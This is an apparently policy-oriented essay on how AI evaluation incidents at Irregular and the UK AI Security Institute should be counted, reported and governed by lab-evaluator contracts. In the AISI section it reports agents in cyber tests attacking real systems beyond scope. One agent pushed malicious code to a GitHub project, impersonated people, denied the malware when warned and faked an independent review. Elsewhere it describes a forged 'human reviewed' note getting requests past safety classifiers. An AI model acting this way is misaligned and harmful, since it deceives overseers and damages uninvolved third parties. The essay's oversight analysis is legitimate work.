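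But the single scenario doesn't account for everything Anthropic reported, since Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The malicious Python package had nothing to do with a coincidence of names, and neither did the research model's scan of roughly 9,000 targets, which ended in a break-in at yet another company. Irregular's post focuses on the scenario with the duplicated name, so its claim is plausible for the announcements that followed Anthropic's but misleading as a summary of everything that went wrong in Irregular's environments.

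Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to the reasoning. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he told The Record in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He is right. If one faulty batch of brakes causes four crashes, an investigator needs to know about the batch, but there were still four crashes, each involving different people.

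Some of the other criticism is weaker. Woodward also saw a contradiction in Irregular's statement that internet access was related to many different incidents at multiple organisations. Irregular may have meant that AISI and OpenAI had problems with internet access in their own tests, which is true and consistent with a single fault at Irregular. The Record faulted the company for not saying whether the affected third parties had been told, but the post says they had, though it gives no dates or details.

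The most damaging complaint is that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were. It wrote of "a few interactions" and "a handful of cases", and put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Readers can't turn that rate into a count without knowing how many simulations Irregular ran. The rate would allow up to nine incidents in 100,000 simulations, or up to 99 in a million. On this point it's hard to disagree with Woodward, who observed that no outsider could show anything in the post to be false.

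The events can be counted as one fault, four affected labs, nine incidents or at least 12 runs. Anthropic has reported four incidents, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each. The number of runs is higher because one of Anthropic's incidents consisted of four runs against the same company. The number of companies is harder to establish. Irregular says that several clients' models targeted the same real domain, so its owner probably appears in more than one lab's total. On the other hand, 15 systems ran the malicious Python package, and Anthropic counts that as one incident.

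### Why the count matters for reporting

A lab that accepts that it has the "same issue" may conclude that it has nothing to report. Under a rule that gave each lab five days to report an incident after learning of it, separate incidents would have separate deadlines. OpenAI heard on 29 July, so it would have had to report by 3 August, and Google by 5 August at the latest. If everything were treated as one incident, a report from Anthropic might appear to cover every lab. The authority would then know about the open connection but not about the companies that Gemini had entered.

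Affected parties also need each incident reported separately. A company wants to know what happened to its own systems, when it happened, and which data or passwords may have been exposed. It can't learn this from another lab's description of the same misconfiguration. A business attacked by several labs' models needs an account of each attack, since each model may have taken different data.

An authority that counts only separate events could receive four reports and miss the fault that connects them. If each report named the evaluator and the scenario, recipients could link them. Without such links, attention goes to whichever company has just made an announcement. Two days after Meta's announcement, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent the company a letter questioning its sandboxing, anomaly detection and rules for lowering safeguards. Those questions were fair, but the connection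 that Irregular had left open was a problem at several labs.

People can also group incidents wrongly when they lack the details. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) counted the Hugging Face breach among Irregular's cases, but that breach was a breakout from a different environment, and OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate. Lowenstein Sandler had warned about this kind of mistake.

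People also use these counts to judge how often models act outside their limits. On 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered a question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. To answer honestly, Anthropic would have to state what it was counting as one incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga writes that four labs disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, while his own tally is probably over 80. The difference may come partly from cases the labs never announced and partly from a different way of counting. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for the *Muse Spark 1.1* case, so it does not fold Meta's break-in into Anthropic's.

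Three US government bodies have since offered a definition that leans towards counting events. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which is voluntary, defines a control incident as an "occurrence" in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. The nine cases would probably count separately under this definition, because it covers agents' actions, and an open internet connection is not an action. A lab could still argue that some of the cases don't count at all, because "uninstructed" means that nobody directed the agent to take the action, and these models had instructions to attack a company with that name.

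## Government AI institutes as evaluators and as recipients of reports

Labs already give AISI a great deal of confidential safety information, so it is an obvious place to report an evaluation incident. But on 28 July, the day after Anthropic warned Irregular, AISI discovered that one of its own tests had gone wrong, and it had to work out whom to tell and how soon.

### The test

To compare a new cyber range with one it already used, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total, starting on Saturday 25 July. It had deliberately left internet access on and the labs' cyber classifiers off. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several systems as out of scope but set no rules for using the internet.

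AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of scope in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run in 35. These rates do not reliably predict how either model would behave in another test, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

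The software developer Simon Willison reproduced AISI's diagram of that agent's actions, which spanned about a day and a half, and quoted at length from the technical report (Willison, 2026). The agent searched GitHub for keywords from its task, found a project that it apparently took to be part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. When someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second fake account to post a supporting review, timed to look independent.

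GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and used it while looking for a way into the range. It also put a server with exploit code on the public internet, though OpenAI reports no evidence that any real outside system contacted the server. A lab that saw only its own model's transcripts would have understood only part of the incident. Only AISI had information about both models' actions, which gave it a good reason to tell both labs early.

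Willison was more surprised by the lack of network restrictions than by the attacks. His criticism of the missing restrictions is fair, and AISI has since accepted it. But the open connection explains how the agent reached GitHub, not why it invented a second reviewer after somebody had caught it. AISI traces part of the behaviour to a faulty prompt, which in some runs made the task falsely appear to have no legitimate solution. In other runs, the agent had the correct instructions and still went out of scope.

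### From the alert to the public statement

AISI's technical report is numbered INC-2026-07-28-01, which appears to include the date AISI declared the incident. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* takes its account of the afternoon of 28 July from that report. The other dates come from AISI and OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The evaluation starts, and so does the out-of-scope activity |
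| 28 July, morning | Security monitoring flags data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from |
| 28 July, within an hour of the alert | AISI ends all the runs and isolates the machines |
| 28 July, later | AISI disables access to the tested models for all users, and briefs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other authorities |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI |
| By 4 August, exact day not public | AISI tells Anthropic, and also GitHub |
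| 4 August | AISI publishes a summary and the technical report |

AISI dates the start of the incident to 25 July, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* dates it to 26 July. A legal deadline counted from when an incident occurred would depend on details like this.

AISI told the NCSC, the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, on the day of the alert, and told OpenAI six days later. The alert concerned a Mythos 5 run, and AISI reviewed the other runs over the following hours and days. It has not said when it reached the GPT-5.6 Sol run, so it is unclear whether it was slower to report than Irregular, which warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If AISI reached the run on 2 August, it told OpenAI almost at once.

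Even so, AISI could have sent a provisional warning on 28 July, because GPT-5.6 Sol had been running with the same open connection. The warning would have taken little effort and would have let OpenAI check whether other testers had given its models similar access. AISI instead notified OpenAI on 3 August, one day before publication, which left time to write a statement but hardly enough to investigate.

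Neither AISI nor Anthropic has said when Anthropic learned of the incident, so the gap could be anything from a few hours to a week. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) describes Anthropic's first public reaction, a post on X saying that it was working with AISI to gather further details and was running its own investigation. Anthropic would probably have known more if it had held the transcripts for a week, so it may have heard late too. If it did, it did not complain publicly. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* includes a statement in which the company thanked AISI for its "leadership on this incident".

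Anthropic also had information that AISI could have used before its test. On 24 July, the day before AISI started its runs, Anthropic identified its own three incidents. In one of them Mythos 5, the same model, had published a malicious package on the real internet. If AISI had known this on the 24th, it would have had a strong reason to cut the internet connection or postpone the test. Nobody has said whether Anthropic warned AISI before the runs began, and Anthropic didn't tell even Irregular until the 27th. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July was also a public warning of a sort. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

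AISI needed a quick, rough warning that Mythos 5 might attack real systems if it could reach them. A rule that required labs to report only confirmed incidents, and gave them several days to do it, would not have helped here.

### Who supervises AISI

Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It answers to ministers and, through them, to Parliament. Dunton also calls it a "watchdog", which is misleading if the word means a body that can enforce rules. The department can order changes, and a parliamentary committee can ask questions, but no independent body appears to be permanently responsible for investigating AISI tests that go wrong.

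The NCSC comes closest, but it is more of an adviser and colleague. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the NCSC supported the security work that AISI did before resuming most of its tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions that AISI has also consulted the NCSC on the design of the harder cyber ranges built since April. This is sensible work for a cyber agency, but it would make it awkward for the NCSC to judge whether AISI had built or run a range badly. AISI has planned an outside review by METR, which already works with it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

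Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). In July AISI was in the position Sunak had in mind, because it designed the test, investigated the failure, and decided how serious it was.

The evidence so far suggests that AISI reported fairly honestly. Within a week it published a 35-page report giving the number of runs, the number of actions for each model, and its own errors, including faulty prompts and a lack of monitoring designed to watch tests in real time. Irregular has not yet given a count of incidents. In October, AISI followed up with an inquiry into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis (AISI, 2026).

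It still matters that AISI assessed itself, because some of the facts are open to interpretation. AISI concluded that no real-world harm had resulted, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code ran it in their own isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. That person seems to have lost nothing, so AISI's conclusion is reasonable. But the OECD's monitor counted unauthorised intrusion as harm in the Irregular cases, and the AI Incident Database names AISI among the alleged deployers of the system and lists software developers, maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed. An outside investigator might agree with AISI, but AISI shouldn't be the only one to decide whether there was harm.

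AISI also depends on the labs it tests, because they choose whether to give it access to their models, although they don't pay it as Irregular's clients pay Irregular. In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Indian Express. AISI therefore has a reason to keep labs happy, and labs have a reason to stay on good terms with the institute that will test their next models. These incentives could lead either side to delay unwelcome news. There is no sign that AISI softened its August report, which named both labs and specified which model did what.

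The American institute, CAISI, has much the same double role. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. The institute tests frontier models, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the voluntary practices published in October draw on this experience. The practices also ask labs and evaluators to share their incidents with the institute and with a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). If one of the institute's own tests went wrong, it would be both the reporting party and one of the two recipients, so only the NSA centre would receive new information.

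### What the labs and institutes have agreed

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public description of a lab's dealings with these institutes. Anthropic calls the work voluntary and also refers to its "respective agreements" with the two bodies. An agreement that a lab signs voluntarily can still impose obligations, such as confidentiality.

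Before release, Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of its safeguards, models with protection ranging from full to none, a list of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers. The institutes reported the weaknesses they found. In one case, a false note saying a human had reviewed a request could get the request past the classifiers entirely. Another attack was so general that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness. Anthropic and the institutes were in daily contact during critical phases.

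AISI works in a similar way with OpenAI. AISI's testers got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, The Indian Express reports, and they share such results with the company so that it can fix the weaknesses. The public sees much less. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted 22 unnamed models that AISI had evaluated, but only two evaluations that it had published in detail.

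These arrangements concern findings about a lab's model. An evaluation incident is partly such a finding, but it is also partly a failure by the tester, which Anthropic's account doesn't cover. The account sets out no duty for an institute to tell the lab when a test goes wrong, no duty for a lab to tell an institute about incidents elsewhere, and no deadline for either. Anthropic was writing about safeguards in 2025, before these incidents, so a confidential agreement could still contain such a clause. OpenAI provided better evidence on 4 August, when it promised to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside testing. That promise suggests its agreements had no working deadline.

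The daily contact that Anthropic describes suggests that AISI had no trouble reaching the labs in July. There seems to have been no agreement on when AISI should contact them or how much evidence it should have first.

In the United States, an executive order in June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up voluntary agreements for testing advanced models before wide release. The administration had settled the details of the cybersecurity tests by the end of August, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. But it had not publicly explained how it would measure or report the results, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). A partnership with CAISI can also be for work other than testing a lab's unreleased model. The data company Scale AI used its partnership to write a set of 600 chemistry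 questions for assessing models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA go further than anything public in Britain because they name a recipient for incident reports. The agencies ask organisations to report near misses as well as incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The article's examples of incidents include unauthorised communication with outsiders, which fits the emails that AISI's agent sent to the maintainers.

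The incident practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, so they can't impose a deadline. They ask organisations to inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A lab could reasonably take that to mean three days or three months. NIST is still studying what information AI incident reports should contain, and plans a community of interest where organisations can share lessons (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). AISI said in October that it would develop technical practices with industry.

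| Arrangement | Status | What the parties share | Public deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with AISI and CAISI | Voluntary, under agreements | Model access and safeguard details one way, weaknesses the other | None |
| US testing agreements under the June 2026 order | Voluntary | Not explained publicly | None |
| US practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Incidents and near misses, with CAISI and the NSA | None that binds |

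On a plain reading, Anthropic's August conditions for outside testers also apply to AISI, which means a private company is telling a government institute how to contain a test. That arrangement is odd, but it is hard to object to after the events of July.

### The international network

Several governments have institutes like AISI, and these institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint project by Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking. The United States is not listed as a participant.

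The network ran this exercise to learn how to test agents well. The participants treated the scores as secondary, and in the fraud and leaks part they identified the models only by letters. They also gave the agents tools that imitated actions, such as sending money, without carrying them out. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test less realistic but helped avoid real-world effects. AISI instead allowed internet access in its July test to make it more realistic.

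None of this is a channel for reporting incidents. If an institute in Tokyo or Singapore had been testing Mythos 5 with an open connection on 29 July, no published procedure would have required AISI to warn it. AISI may have warned other institutes privately, since it briefed the NCSC and other authorities it hasn't named. If it didn't, they learned of the danger on 4 August, when the public did.

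A shared channel could be simple. The AISI case would clearly call for an alert under Gomez and colleagues' escalation procedure, because it revealed a weakness that affected others. To send one, the institutes would need a list of contacts, an agreement on what they can pass on about a lab's unreleased model, and a promise to send a warning before the investigation is complete. The agreement would be the hardest to get, because a lab that shares secrets with AISI may not have consented to sharing them with eight other governments. The institutes could split the warning, as an evaluator could for competing clients, and leave the model out of the first message.

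OpenAI promised in August to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other labs within weeks to discuss safer testing. Nobody has yet published a common procedure for incidents as a result.

### Telling an institute and telling a regulator

AISI doesn't approve or ban models, but it passes its findings to developers (Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). The government set up the institute to inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation (UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*), and left the regulating to others.

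Public statements often don't make this difference clear. The "authorities" that Google says it notified about Gemini could be an institute, a cyber agency, the police or a regulator, and only some of these could have ordered Google to do anything. The American practices are clearer because they separate legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA, from voluntary sharing with CAISI.

As of late 2026, the UK has no statute that requires a lab to report an evaluation incident to AISI or anyone else. It also has no general AI law that could contain such a duty. Regulators apply the laws they already enforce, which cover some evaluation incidents but were not written for them.

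Data protection law is the most likely to apply. An organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to the data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the company whose user database Claude Opus 4.7 entered had been British, the duty to report would normally have fallen on that company, and its 72 hours would have started when it learned of the breach from Anthropic. Anthropic could have waited a month to tell the company without missing that deadline. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but it doesn't require anyone to report it.

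One reasonable argument for keeping AISI free of enforcement powers is that labs give it unprotected models and lists of their own weaknesses, and might share much less with a body that could fine them. American aviation deals with this problem by splitting reports between two bodies. Pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, while aircraft operators must report serious accidents to a federal investigator.

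Britain has something like the first half of that system but not the second. AISI would be a good recipient for near misses and early warnings because it knows the models and has about 100 staff, some of them from the intelligence agencies. Reports of incidents that affect outsiders should be compulsory and go to a body that can act on them, with a copy to AISI. That body would also have to receive reports about AISI's own tests, since AISI can't usefully report to itself.

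## What agreements between labs and evaluators require

Where no law sets a deadline for an evaluator to warn a lab, the two can set their own by contract and agree on whom else the evaluator may tell. Outsiders can rarely check these terms because labs usually grant deep access through custom contracts that the public seldom sees, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

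The best public evidence of what these agreements require is a set of contract excerpts at the end of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts make "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential too, which helps explain the secrecy around these agreements. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and it may have changed its terms since the incidents of 2026.

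### What OpenAI's clauses would do in an incident

Under the excerpts, an evaluator must keep secret whatever an unreleased model produces, along with its own "work product" from the job. The evaluator may publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. It may disclose what a law or a court requires, but it must try to limit what it reveals and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

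These terms suit a research paper, which can wait a few weeks for approval, much better than an emergency. Suppose an unreleased OpenAI model breaks into a small company's server during a test. The evaluator can tell OpenAI at once. But the transcript is the output of an unreleased model, so the evaluator would seem to need written permission before passing any of it to the affected company, another lab or a government institute. The American practices of October 2026 include sharing incidents with CAISI, but they are voluntary and so don't count as a legal requirement. An evaluator that followed them without asking OpenAI first could therefore breach its contract.

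A careful lawyer would advise a tester to ask OpenAI before phoning a victim, even though OpenAI seems very unlikely to sue over the call. Asking takes time. A lab could avoid this delay by adding one sentence to its agreement that gives evaluators standing permission to warn affected parties and named authorities.

An evaluator is probably freer to discuss its own mistakes. An open internet connection in Irregular's environment is a fact about Irregular, and the excerpts exempt information that the evaluator already rightfully held. The evaluator could probably warn every client that a scenario was faulty, if it gave no further details, unless a lab could claim the scenario as work product made for it.

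By contrast, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default. However, that advice is about explaining how a test worked and what it found, and an evaluator bound by OpenAI's terms would still need approval to follow it.

Anthropic has published its requirements for suppliers but little of its contract wording. Suppliers that store or host its data must run a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications, according to Anthropic's transparency pages. These checks mostly cover defences against intruders rather than faults like Irregular's, which let a model get out.

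### The terms that would make notice work

A contract must first settle what triggers a warning. According to SC Media's commentary, most incident clauses cover only the client's own engagement, so the vendor must warn a client if, for example, it exposed that client's data or passwords. Under such a clause, Irregular would not have had to warn OpenAI on 27 July, when it learned from Anthropic that its own environment had been open to the internet. It would have had to do so only once it found that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website. The commentary proposes that the evaluator instead be required to notify every client whose runs used a materially defective configuration or shared service, no matter whose test exposed the defect.

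A reasonable suspicion should be enough to require an evaluator to notify its client. The first message needs to say only that an environment may have been open between certain dates and that the client should stop using it. No lab is known to have published an agreement with a deadline for such a message, and OpenAI promised only in August to set clearer procedures. A 24-hour deadline would not be too strict for a firm like Irregular, which can complete an entire evaluation in two or three days.

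The message also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular on the Monday, so a contract should name people on both sides who can be reached at weekends and can halt a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a lab make one senior employee formally accountable for evaluators' findings, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The paper's recommendations are for evaluators working inside a lab, but outside testers need the same route when their warnings go unanswered.

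Labs and evaluators can't rely on informal contacts. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, one of the groups now working inside the company, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever side is right, an employee who knows about a break-in might now hesitate to call an evaluator, and a written duty to call would help.

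Either side can usually stop a run, the evaluator by shutting down its machines and the lab by cutting off access to the model. An evaluator that halts a pre-release test over a false alarm may deliver its results late, so the contract should let either side stop without penalty and guarantee the evaluator payment for the interrupted work.

Logs are a harder problem, because labs deliberately avoid keeping some of them. Anthropic gives eligible external evaluators "zero data retention" access, which means it doesn't store the content of their tests. OpenAI offers the same where needed. This keeps an evaluator's private test questions out of the lab's records, but it can leave the evaluator with the only copy of what the model did. Anthropic found the Irregular incidents by searching transcripts it held, and it couldn't do that for tests run with zero data retention.

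The evaluator should therefore have to keep its logs for a fixed period, keep them longer once anyone suspects an incident, and review them soon after each test. Lowenstein Sandler warns that stored logs are no safeguard if nobody reads them, and the Irregular cases support this, since nobody noticed them for months.

Control over publication has little effect on the first warning but determines how much the public eventually learns. OpenAI's terms on publication have improved somewhat. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could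 not independently reveal what it had removed.

Apollo got better terms in November, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. So if an employee mentioned an unannounced break-in and Apollo found no other evidence, OpenAI could keep the details out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm them.

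OpenAI's excerpts don't allocate liability. If a model attacks a third party through a misconfigured environment, the evaluator can blame the model and the lab can blame the environment, each with some justification. A contract can decide which of them bears the cost, though it can't cancel the victim's own claims. It can also keep the fear of liability from delaying a warning, for example by stating that giving notice is not an admission of fault and that an evaluator loses any cap on its liability if it gives notice late.

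### Asking months later

Even a well-drafted notice clause depends on the evaluator realising which clients a fault affected. SC Media's commentary proposes that agreements also give clients a retrospective right. If an evaluator discovers a serious defect in its infrastructure, a client could require it to check the client's past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Clients whose runs were unaffected would also be told, which they can't count on today.

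The evaluator can do this only if it recorded how it set up each run. Otherwise, it has to reconstruct the setups from logs that may have expired, with help from a team that may not have run the test. The proposed record is short, and labs already ask for some of it for other reasons. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published two months before the Irregular cases came to light, lists what a test report should include so that readers can interpret the score. One item is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it through the task.

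| Record for each run | Question it answers after a fault | On OpenAI's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the environment or harness | Did this run use the faulty build? | Harness, but not its version |
| Network access actually in force | Could the model reach the internet? | No |
| Permitted targets and addresses | Did any belong to a real company? | No, only a description of the tasks |
| Model and safeguards | Which model ran, and with which filters off? | Yes |
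| Whether clients shared the environment | Could another client's model have affected it? | No |
| Date of the test | Was the fault present that day? | No |
| Reference to the stored evidence | Where is the transcript? | No |

Most of the items missing from OpenAI's list are ones an investigator would have needed in July. The list covers a model's ability to browse, but only as a threat to the score's validity, because the model might look up the answers.

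The entry for network access is the easiest to get wrong. Irregular and Anthropic both believed the environment was sealed, so a record copied from the design would have listed "no internet access" for every affected run, and a search of those records would have found none of them. The entry has to come from a test, such as having the machine try to reach an outside address just before the run starts and logging the result. An evaluator that did this would probably have found the open connection on the first day, before any model could use it. The retrospective right is therefore most valuable for faults nobody thought to test for, such as a fictional company name that turns out to be real.

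Evaluators must also keep the records long enough to help investigate incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic found its January incident between six and eight months after it happened, so an evaluator that deleted everything after three months could not have helped. A year seems a sensible minimum. Labs may object that stored transcripts of an unreleased model could be stolen. The evaluator could partly address this by keeping the short configuration record longer than the transcripts, but a client might then learn that its model had been exposed without being able to find out what the model did.

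A more serious weakness is that the evaluator decides whether its own errors are serious enough to mention, and a client that never hears of an error won't know to ask about it. Clients could reduce this risk by asking for a check every few months, even if no one has reported an error.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who invites it back

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but the hope of another contract could still influence a paid evaluator. Even unpaid evaluators need access to the next model, which the lab can refuse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, with no uniform rules.

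In an incident, this dependence gives the evaluator a reason to describe the model's behaviour gently, or to let the lab choose when the news comes out. The evaluator may also want to hide its own mistake, even if no lab has ever paid it. AISI takes no money from labs, yet it may have been slower to warn OpenAI in July than Irregular, a paid supplier, was. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that stricter independence rules alone wouldn't produce faster warnings, and that a deadline would help more.

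Independence matters more for whether people can believe the eventual account. The main attempt at a standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations founded and chaired by Transluce, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for outside evaluations. In September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under the letter's conditions, a lab may not own or govern an evaluator that works inside the lab, have other significant business with that evaluator, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control, and the lab can ask for redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.

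The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has many gaps. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the lab or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that the answer for METR's November assessment of Anthropic was "No", even though one evaluator was discussing a job there. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR had been open about the talks even though the question didn't capture them. The Forum could easily fix the question. The journal PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

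He also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the lab they assess but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI from the inside. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Such a stake is unlikely to make an evaluator conceal an incident at OpenAI. The greater dangers are that the evaluator might exaggerate an incident or that a rival might learn OpenAI's secrets.

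In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) linked many of the Forum's members to former AI company employees and to funders in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. A donor with shares in a lab might want incidents kept quiet, though one who fears AI would hardly want that. Readers can't tell which kind of donor an evaluator has unless it discloses its donors' holdings, and Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 doesn't require this.

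Labs also have some say over who examines them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Some vetting is reasonable, because an assessor could pass trade secrets to a rival, but a veto also allows a lab to reject an assessor who caused it trouble in an earlier evaluation.

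Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction, and standard terms so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Waiting periods would also protect the labs' secrets. But few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at a lab, so waiting periods would make auditors harder to hire.

Even with disclosure rules and waiting periods, a lab can choose not to invite an evaluator back. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that labs pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, convening the first contributors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise treats collecting the money and choosing who receives it as separate tasks. With a fund, labs would no longer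 pay their evaluators directly. This would help much less if the labs' own association chose the evaluators, or if each lab could still refuse access to the evaluators the fund selected.

None of these measures would stop an evaluator from concealing its own errors. Brundage and colleagues' idea of an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation comes closest, because such a body could use that power against an evaluator that didn't report a fault. But it might be reluctant to do so when several labs rely on that evaluator and few others are qualified.

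### Protecting testers, and giving them somewhere to report

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish a tester who acts in good faith and follows certain rules. The idea arose mainly for researchers who test models without a contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that these researchers risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Speakers at a 2024 workshop called for such protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

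Contracted evaluators already have permission to test, but they need protection when they warn somebody without the lab's approval or report something the lab dislikes. In its letter, the Forum asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The main objection to a broad safe harbour is that it could leave victims with nobody to hold responsible. If the tester is immune and the lab blames the tester's environment, the company whose database the model entered may have to bear its own losses. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid this "liability gap", and would protect only auditors who follow established best practice. But a tester can act in good faith and still be careless, as seems to have happened at Irregular. It would be safer to protect the act of reporting and leave liability for the break-in unchanged. A lab's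 promise not to sue could never bind the victim or a prosecutor anyway.

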